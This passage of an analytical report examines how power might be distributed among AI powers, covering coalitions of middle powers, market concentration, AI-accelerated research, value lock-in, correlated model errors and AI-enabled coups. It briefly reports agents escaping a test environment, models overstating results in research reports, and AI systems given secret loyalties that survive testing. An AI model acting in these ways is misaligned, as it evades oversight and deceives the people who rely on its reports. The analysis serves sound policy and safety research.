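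A proposal linked to ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that want to prevent superintelligence, would use such a coalition to stop the superpowers from building it. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and imports of AI services, then impose sanctions that could end in complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat dangerous AI research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population.

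The EU and India together would just about pass both tests, so the threshold is reachable in principle. But it measures size, so a coalition could pass it without Taiwan or South Korea. Leicht praises the proposal as honest about what it would take to stop a superpower, but considers it politically impossible. The plan includes no way to back down, and any member that defected could expect a generous reward from Washington. If five essential members each independently had an 80 percent chance of resisting such an offer, the chance of all five resisting would be only 33 percent.

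A multi-sovereign version of MAIM, the deterrence scheme based on sabotage, would give middle powers a more formal veto. An international organisation would concentrate most frontier compute at a few remote sites, and a minority of member states, perhaps 30 percent, could vote to switch it off. France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, would help get the superpowers to join by warning them of escalating measures against uncontrolled projects, with missile strikes as a last resort. The shared switch would protect small countries from being outvoted on a matter of survival. But the superpowers would first have to give up control of their most valuable technology, and it is hard to imagine France firing missiles at American data centres to force them to.

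### If AI starts improving itself

All these strategies depend on middle powers keeping something the leader needs. Segal warns that middle powers may never catch up if advanced models need enormous resources and can also speed up AI research. Forethought imagines an extreme case in which the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output. In the voting example, this corresponds to a shift from 45, 45 and 10 to 55, 35 and 10, which gives the largest party a majority without the small party's support.

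Hardware might give middle powers a little more time. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year, a country that lost access to all new chips would, after one year, have a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years, a ninth. But if AI systems greatly sped up algorithmic progress, the leader could advance quickly on the chips it already had. It might then design its own replacements for Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, although building them would still take time.

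Falling behind economically would also weaken middle powers at home. Leicht points out that the American government can tax AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs, whereas for a middle power much of the revenue would go abroad. An economy that grows 3 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival takes more than 20 years to lose half its relative size, but with a gap of 10 points it takes about seven.

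Forethought gives one reason for optimism. AI produces little value without factories, physical labour, expertise and established businesses, and most of these are outside the United States. If several American developers compete on price, much of the gain could go to their foreign customers. The argument is weaker if robots can replace the labour, if only one developer is left, or if Washington restricts what the developers can sell.

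As a fallback, Forethought suggests that middle powers demand that American superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack other countries or take away their sovereignty. To be certain of this, they would have to know that no future American government could retrain, replace or shut down the system. Forethought compares checking this to predicting who would win a civil war, and admits that Americans might think it insane to hand power to AI irrevocably. It still advises middle powers to start pressing for limits on military AI now, because they will have less to bargain with if the American lead grows.

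## Whether power drifts toward one pole or toward diffusion

A world with a few AI powers could end because one power pulls so far ahead that the others no longer count, or because so many catch up that nobody stands out. Which is likelier depends on how a power's growth relates to its size. Suppose the strength of each power, *Y*, grows at a speed of

*k* × *Y*^*a*.

If *a* is 1, a power that is twice as strong gains twice as much, so all the powers grow by the same percentage and their ratios never change. If *a* is greater than 1, the strongest power grows by the largest percentage and pulls away. If *a* is less than 1, the others catch up. Nobody has measured *a* for AI, but most arguments about where power is heading are in effect about whether *a* is above or below 1.

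### Scale, revenue and mergers

Training a frontier model costs a great deal, while answering one more request costs very little. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that this favours developers with many customers, who can spread the cost of training across them. The same model can plan a holiday and look for errors in code, so one developer can serve many industries. Spending on compute for frontier systems has roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If costs grow faster than the market, fewer developers can afford to stay in it.

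Suppose AI developers together earn $60 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $15 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support four developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year while total earnings only double, then after two years developers together earn $240 billion but each must spend $135 billion, so the market can support only one. If earnings also triple, it can still support four. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or earnings would grow faster.

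So far the market has grown fast enough to keep up with spending on compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, much faster than its compute spending. An early lead has also disappeared once before. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Social networks tend toward a single winner partly because people join the one their friends use. ChatGPT doesn't become much more useful to one person when others use it, and habit probably protects the leaders more than this effect does.

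Revenue also buys compute, which helps produce better models, which bring in more revenue. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Skilled researchers tend to go where the compute is, since they want to work on the largest models. But this loop doesn't always favour the biggest company. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had only about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI, and a year later it had the leading public model.

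Mergers concentrate an industry more abruptly. Combining two companies with percentage shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ raises the HHI by 2 × *s*₁ × *s*₂. If Meta's and SpaceXAI's laboratories merged, the HHI for compute use by the five leading developers would rise by about 326 points, from 2,220 to about 2,550. The deals that Korinek and Vipra describe were smaller and less direct. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. These deals removed possible challengers without combining any of the leaders.

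### A single Western project

A government could also force or persuade its country's developers to combine into a single project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have no Western rival to race against, and it could draw on the government's best security. But it would hold far more power than any one company does now. No competitor would have the expertise to expose its misconduct, and it would have much less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would be harmful on balance, though they are very unsure.

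Pooling chips would speed up American development, but perhaps by less than expected. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. *Effective compute* counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If chips and algorithms each improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a one-off 3.5-fold increase is worth about seven months of progress. At best, that would double the average American lead over China. Bureaucracy could reduce the gain, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories or trying harder to steal the American project's model.

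Some people think centralisation is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a second project can still make money if revenues are more than double the cost of training. They also suggest ways to stop a leading company from pulling far ahead, such as making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a tenfold gap is just over a year of progress. The rule would therefore change little while the leading companies are only months apart, but if progress became four times as fast, it would limit the lead to about three months.

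In 2026 the American government moved toward controlling the country's AI developers but did not merge them. For example, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users but left the company in charge of its own research. Merging the companies into a single project would leave one American developer instead of several, but the United States and China would still be two poles unless that project also left China far behind.

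### How an equal lag becomes a growing gap

Followers can stay the same number of months behind the leaders and still fall further behind in capability. If progress became four times as fast, a seven-month lag would grow from 8 to 33 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep the gap at 8 points, followers would have to cut their lag to less than two months.

That may be impossible, however good they are at copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would have to train its own model, which might take three months. At the faster pace, the frontier would gain 14 points in that time.

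### An economy that outgrows the others

Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, large economies can grow for decades without their relative sizes changing much, which is what happens when *a* is 1. AGI might change this because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend. In Davidson's illustration, each economy grows as the square of its size, so *a* is 2 and

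*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting size. The table sets *k* to 1 and starts two economies at 0.6 and 0.4. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger one's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 13.5 | 93% |

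Little seems to happen for most of this period, and then the larger economy grows much faster than the smaller one. The smaller economy has still grown two and a half times by time 1.5. The formula can't hold forever, since it gives the larger economy infinite output at time 1.67. Most economists also don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

The result depends mainly on the assumptions that the economies don't trade and don't learn from each other. If countries trade freely, they grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the remaining three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country therefore first needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

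Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The comparison works only if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, because a 25 percent share can't grow that much.

Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. The leader might also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms.

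The assumption that nobody learns from anyone else matters more. Suppose each economy in the table instantly learned whatever the other discovered, so that the growth rate of both depended on their combined output. They would then grow by the same percentage, so the ratio would stay at 1.5 rather than rise. The follower catches up only if copying takes fewer resources than discovering, as it did for Japan and China in the twentieth century.

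Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, and the government would have to block those sales even though they would make the country richer. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also do it.

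A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy will become much easier once AI systems do all the research, because humans won't know the important secrets and so can't leak them or take them to a competitor. This assumes that the AI systems do as they are told, and OpenAI's agents did not when they escaped their test environment in July. Rivals can also learn secrets from products, by taking apart a robot or by training a model on answers they buy from another model.

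The members of a winning bloc might also have reason to be nervous. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong national government could prevent this.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would need more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that doubled in number every month, it would pass that level after nine months. But he originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would give governments and competitors about nine years to respond. He later added that faster doubling would be more plausible if AI had first improved its own software very rapidly.

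### Whether AI is already speeding up its owner's research

If better AI makes AI research faster, the leader pulls away even when its rivals have as many chips. The leading companies already use AI heavily. Huxiu reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about a project's direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has been doubling roughly every month. None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes, because a company can use ten times as much AI on work that was not slowing its research.

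*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something closer to research speed. It gave models eight new AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. The tested model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and a second model, the same in every test, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts tried every task under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best of them.

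A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

At that rate, a follower seven months behind would get only a fifth as much research out of each hour of computing as the leader, compared with about 70 percent at the old rate. The 95 percent range for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which would put the leader's advantage anywhere between about 2.6 and 17 times. AI researchers are also cheap. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, so a company with plenty of chips can run many AI researchers.

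Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which better research judgement can make progress self-reinforcing even after coding is fully automated. The probability that judgement alone would be enough for this rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and their other results give some reason to doubt it. The quality of the models' final answers, ignoring the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of accelerating. This may be because progress on a task slows as the easy gains run out. An expert can spend half the time on the last small improvement, so a slightly better model can pass the expert's final score much sooner without getting much further.

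The models were also better at combining known methods than at inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions, and it found no component new to the published literature in any of them. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. The tasks are also small and have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the fall could have been due to chance.

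*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested invention more directly. Models had to find a new training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models also overstated their results in their reports. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for quicker ways to train a small language model, and none produced a fundamentally new method.

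Agents are also poor at changing direction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. When reviewers criticised the findings, the agents added caveats.

AI is probably speeding up research that tunes and combines known methods. This is already a large part of the work, and speeding it up gives an advantage to whoever has the best models and the most chips. But developers can't yet rely on models to discover the next big idea on their own, and big ideas have produced some of the largest jumps. As long as people make those discoveries, competitors can hire the researchers who make them.

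### What followers can copy

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up. Many Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A more efficient method helps the follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both halve their training costs, the tenfold gap remains.

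Inventing better methods looks like the least promising way to catch up with the leader, although companies short of chips have a reason to find methods that need less compute, and DeepSeek has published several influential ones. Most of a laboratory's compute goes on experiments, so the leader can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Some inventions, such as the transformer, also help the leader more because they save a larger fraction of the compute in large training runs than in small ones.

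Copying is easier than inventing, partly because people who know that something is possible have a better idea of where to look. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months and with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them. But the leader can copy too, especially when followers publish their weights, and it can hire the followers' staff.

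Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps followers much more than leaders, because the leader has no stronger model to train on. Another model can gain much of the reasoning skill of DeepSeek's R1 by training on only about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from its answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Distillation transfers some skills better than others. A very small model trained on R1's answers scored 84 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97, and 34 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72. Distilled models tend to do worse on tasks that need broad knowledge, and developers still need to do their own trial-and-error training to make a model reason well in many settings. The leader can also stop selling access to its best model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, so that followers have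 to distill from an older one.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the disadvantage severalfold, but that all three routes together don't make up for a tenfold gap. The lag gives a rough check. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about a year behind. The average Chinese lag of seven months corresponds to a gap of only 3.6 times, so followers seem to make up a factor of nearly three by copying and distilling. The estimate is loose, partly because some Chinese developers have more compute than MiniMax and Z.ai.

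The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability also keeps falling. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two consequences. More developers can afford to train a model as good as last year's best (the *access effect*), but the same savings let the richest developers train a better model than they otherwise could (the *performance effect*). If the cost falls threefold each year, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford the leader's present model in about two years, even if its own budget never grows, but by then the leader will have a better one.

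Falling costs spread each capability without necessarily making the powers more equal. The industrial revolution is a discouraging precedent. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, even though Mali has had access to much of the technology for generations.

Stealing a model could close the gap immediately, but perhaps only temporarily. A government that stole the weights of the best American model would not necessarily have the methods or chips to train its successor. If China stole it, the United States could still run about five times as many copies. To stay level, the thief would have to keep stealing, and each theft would give the victim a reason to improve its security. If AI research became much faster, though, a single well-timed theft could matter enormously,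 because the stolen model could help build the next one.

Some evidence suggests that followers are catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved with each era, falling to 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1, and 4.8 months in the current era of AI agents. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model begins each one. If the current era began with GPT-5.2 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the catch-up time would be six months. Cloutier and colleagues also prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their tests.

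### Which way each arrangement leans

The duopoly of states is slowly shifting toward the United States. China has kept its lag fairly steady by copying well, but copying works less well when progress speeds up or the leaders keep their best models to themselves. China's supply of chips is also likely to fall further behind over the next two or three years. A growing gap in AI would not by itself end China's status as a pole, because China would still have its nuclear weapons and industry. If China's lag on private tests were still seven months or less at the end of 2028, despite a much larger American advantage in chips, copying would have mattered more than compute. If Chinese factories began producing advanced chips in large numbers, the duopoly might become more equal.

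The American companies are tending toward two or three leaders rather than one. Rising costs force out smaller competitors, but revenue has grown fast enough to support more than one leader. OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken turns in the lead, which would be surprising if a small advantage in AI research were already growing into a large one. A single winner would look more likely if one company stayed ahead for a year or more, by a widening margin, while its share of compute rose. A government merger of the companies would produce the same result faster. The number of leaders could instead grow if open models took so many paying customers from the current leaders that those companies could no longer afford the next round of training. So far, open models have a much larger share of use than of revenue.

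The tiered world looks the most durable of the three. Falling costs give everyone last year's capability, but they also help the leaders reach the next one, so the lower tiers can improve quickly without reaching the top. If AI research speeds up, the capability gap between the tiers will probably grow even if the lag in months stays the same. But the leaders can't keep quadrupling their compute for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, and if their progress slowed while costs kept falling, the followers would narrow the gap. The clearest sign of this would be a lasting fall in the yearly gain on the Epoch index, together with a shrinking lag for open models. Release dates alone could mislead, though, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

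## Whether a few dominant actors keep values open to revision

If a world with a few AI powers lasts, it matters a great deal whether its people can still correct its mistakes. Unlike a singleton, a world with two or more powers may still give people a better-run country to move to or copy, which is one of the main reasons to prefer a few powers to one.

### How AI could make rule permanent

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define *lock-in* as a large fall in uncertainty about some feature of the long-term future. Before lock-in, the feature could have turned out in many ways, and afterwards in far fewer. The paper calls it global value lock-in when this happens to the values of all powerful actors. This does not require a tyrant. Human extinction counts, and so would groups of settlers leaving for different stars if nobody could ever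 coordinate them again. The definition also covers a society that has thought carefully about its values and is now unlikely to change its mind, which might not be a disaster.

Rulers have always had to rely on people who could desert them, and eventually to leave power to successors with ideas of their own. AI could remove both limits. A ruler could give AI systems detailed goals, use them as soldiers, police and officials, and store copies in many places. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted, a majority of three copies would be corrupted about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. The ruler could also restart an original copy to check whether later ones had drifted. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask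 what the American Constitution means.

It is unclear how much the death of rulers has mattered in the past. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, loyal AI soldiers would extend a dictator's rule more than a cure for ageing would.

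A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", where a government secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10 percent in the first period. If it stays at 10 percent in every period, the regime will eventually fall. If it halves each period, the regime has an 81 percent chance of never falling.

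Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions are feasible but leave open how likely anyone is to build them. They also assume that developers will learn to give AI systems reliable goals, which isn't yet possible. If developers never learn this and keep building stronger systems, the likely result is AI that nobody controls, which wouldn't leave the future in human hands either. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it wouldn't help people living under such a power.

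### Why two powers could both be frozen

Some argue that a few powers are enough to prevent lock-in because their values differ, each can block irreversible moves, and none can absorb another. No single set of values can then take over, so the future supposedly stays open to revision.

Suppose all of this is true of the United States and China, and each government then uses AI to entrench itself at home. MacAskill points out that a country could do this without ruling the world, and the result could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power. The two systems would still differ and neither could conquer the other, but nobody in either country could change anything important. The argument shows that more than one set of values would survive, but not that people could revise any of them.

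Rivals have sometimes forced each other to change. According to Caplan, party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost completely given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and it soon took them up again. Such pressure works on governments that fear defeat or need their citizens' support. A government with a secure defence and an AI workforce would have less reason to fear defeat and less need for that support.

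Strong defences make a duopoly safer, but they also end the conquests and near-defeats that have brought down many bad regimes. MacAskill makes the same point about a world in which defence is permanently easier than attack. Peace is still worth having, and two unchanging blocs are better than one if people can move between them. But having two blocs only hedges against one of them being bad, which is a smaller benefit than the argument was meant to establish.

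### Bargains that nobody can undo

A power that can block an irreversible step may also decide to agree to it. MacAskill describes how two countries could make a treaty permanent. Both would build their military and police AI to obey the treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to confirm this. Such a treaty would solve Fearon's commitment problem, because a rising state could no longer break its promises. It would also bind people who had no say in it, possibly for as long as the AI systems ran.

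In the most extreme version, the powers divide up space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever receives them first can keep them, and all later trades will start from that first division. MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after a rapid advance in AI, since launching small spacecraft towards every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. This is very speculative, but a veto might fail here because a power could launch without asking anyone and nobody could call the craft back.

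A bargain closer to the present would protect both governments from their own people. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States, once it was clearly winning, should guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs in return for an agreement on non-proliferation. China's rulers would keep their position and the United States would keep its lead, but Chinese citizens who wanted a different government would lose any help that outside pressure might have given them. Any joint US–China regime for AI could have a similar effect.

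Suppose two powers must both agree to take some drastic step, and must both agree to undo it. Each has a 30 percent chance of favouring the step and, later, a 50 percent chance of favouring its repeal, with all of these choices independent. The step then has a 9 percent chance of being taken and, if taken, a 25 percent chance of being repealed. For a single power acting alone, the chances would be 30 percent and 50 percent. In this example, mutual vetoes make a drastic step less likely but also harder to undo.

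| Arrangement | Chance of taking the step | Chance of undoing it afterwards | Chance of ending up stuck with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Two powers, permanent treaty | 9% | 25% | 6.75% |
| Two powers, treaty lapses unless both renew it | 9% | 75% | 2.25% |

Having two powers makes mistakes rarer but harder to correct, and on these numbers the first effect is larger. An expiry date helps a lot because either power can then end the step by vetoing its renewal. However, the calculation assumes that the powers judge the step independently. If the step benefits both sets of rulers but harms everyone else, both will favour and renew it, so vetoes protect the powers from each other much better than they protect anyone else.

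They also last only as long as the powers do. If a small lead in AI became impossible to close, as the dominance doctrine predicts, the follower's veto would be worthless. MacAskill himself expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others.

A world body could forbid permanent bargains, but it would have to be stronger than the powers it restrained. Hanson similarly worries that limiting competition between values, as MacAskill wants, would require a central power able to halt change for a while. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. This seems the best answer available, though somebody would still have to decide which sources to approve.

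### The chance that at least one power is good

The numerical case for several powers is simple. If each of *n* actors has an independent 30 percent chance of holding good values, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7^*n*.

If each actor independently has a 30 percent chance of having good values, the chance that at least one does is 51 percent with two actors and 83 percent with five. The later columns of the table relax the assumption of independence by adding a chance that all the actors take their values from a single shared source, in which case they are all good or all bad together. That chance is also the correlation between any two of them.

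| Actors | Independent | 25% chance of a shared source | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 46% | 41% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 70% | 57% | 30% |

A cartel of companies with near-identical models would be close to the last column if the models determined what the companies did. Several recent studies measure how alike models are, mostly by comparing their mistakes, since good models agree when they are right.

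*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second, compared with the 13 and 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

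Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounted for each model's tendency to favour certain options. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models still seemed to share some confident errors. But the test had only 46 questions, and not all results were statistically significant.

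Buying from a different company may give less protection against shared errors than one would hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared how pairs of models judged the same claims, using 15 open-weight models from five families and reading their verdicts from their internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims, for example, two independent models would both accept 1 percent of them, compared with 3.3 percent at a correlation of 0.26 and 4.2 percent at 0.36. Changing families therefore recovers only a small part of the benefit of independence. Kohli (2026), cited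 in the same paper, found that nine leading models acting as judges carry only about two independent votes. If nine actors' values overlapped that much, and each actor had a 30 percent chance of having good values, the chance that at least one did would be 51 percent, instead of 96 percent if they were independent.

That evidence concerns facts rather than values, however, and the evidence from open-ended questions is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 such questions from more than 70 models. On a scale where identical answers score 100 percent, different models' answers were on average 71 to 82 percent similar. China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81 percent, so the similarity extends to models from the two states most likely to be dominant AI powers.

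Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same question will look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs passed the 80 percent mark that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a question didn't explain all of the similarity. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be, and changing the prompt made the models' answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

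A good objection to all of this evidence is that similar models can have owners with different values. Washington and Beijing could run copies of the same model and give them opposite instructions. For now, people still choose most of the goals, so the owners' values matter more than the models' tendencies.

The reply gets weaker as owners hand over more decisions to AI. If both governments ask similar models whether a new weapon is safe, both may get the same wrong answer, and neither will use its veto. The owners aren't fully independent of each other either. The heads of five American AI companies live under the same laws and compete for the same investors and staff. The two governments probably differ more than the five companies do, so the chance that at least one actor is good may be nearly as high with two states as with five firms from one country.

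### What a good minority could get by trading

One good actor among five might not achieve much. If each actor has a 30 percent chance of being good and all have equal shares of the world's resources, good actors hold 30 percent of those resources on average, whether there are one, two or five actors. When each actor gets results in proportion to its share, having more actors makes total failure less likely but doesn't improve the average result. The average improves only if a good actor can trade its share for something it values more.

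MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think such trades could be very valuable. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they imagine that most people want a pleasant common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. If trade could give the holders of any represented set of values 80 percent of what they wanted, a world of five independent actors would achieve about 67 percent on average, compared with 30 percent without trade.

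Trade works badly when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing for incompatible uses. Two groups that each want the universe devoted to their own god have little to offer each other, and either might reach a better deal with an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem to grow, because very rich actors may satisfy their modest wants and spend the rest of their wealth on goals that can use unlimited resources.

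Threats could do more damage. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources, and Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. People with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their share through extortion. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could outweigh everything gained from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem deeply and that little has been published on it, partly because discussing threats may encourage people to make them.

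Adding actors makes this danger worse. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being willing to make such threats, the chance that at least one is willing rises from 19 percent with two actors to 41 percent with five. Adding actors also raises the chance that at least one is good, but the case for more powers still depends on some way of preventing extortion.

### Who holds power inside each pole

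MacAskill and Moorhouse's hopes for trade depend on good values surviving in a minority that could be as small as one person in a million. Concentrated power makes it less likely that anyone from such a minority will hold power. Suppose 1 percent of people hold the values that would prove best. If one randomly chosen person ruled each pole, the chance that at least one ruler held those values would be 2 percent with two poles and 5 percent with five. If 50 randomly chosen people shared power in each of two poles, the chance would be 63 percent. Sharing power more widely within two poles can therefore do far more for pluralism than adding three poles with one ruler each. Real rulers aren't a random sample, though, and MacAskill expects those who seize power to be worse than average.

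But AI could also help one person or a small group seize power within a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order. The leaders of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that survives testing and takes effect after the armed forces have adopted them. Or a few insiders could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover and break into networks. None of these requires beating a foreign power, so a balance between the United States and China would do little to prevent them.

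Rivalry between AI powers might even widen the routes to a coup within them. A government that fears its rival has reasons to adopt military AI quickly, keep its best systems secret and merge its developers into one project. Each of these steps makes a coup easier. The strongest American models are already internal, which makes a coup by insiders more feasible, although that is no evidence that anyone intends one.

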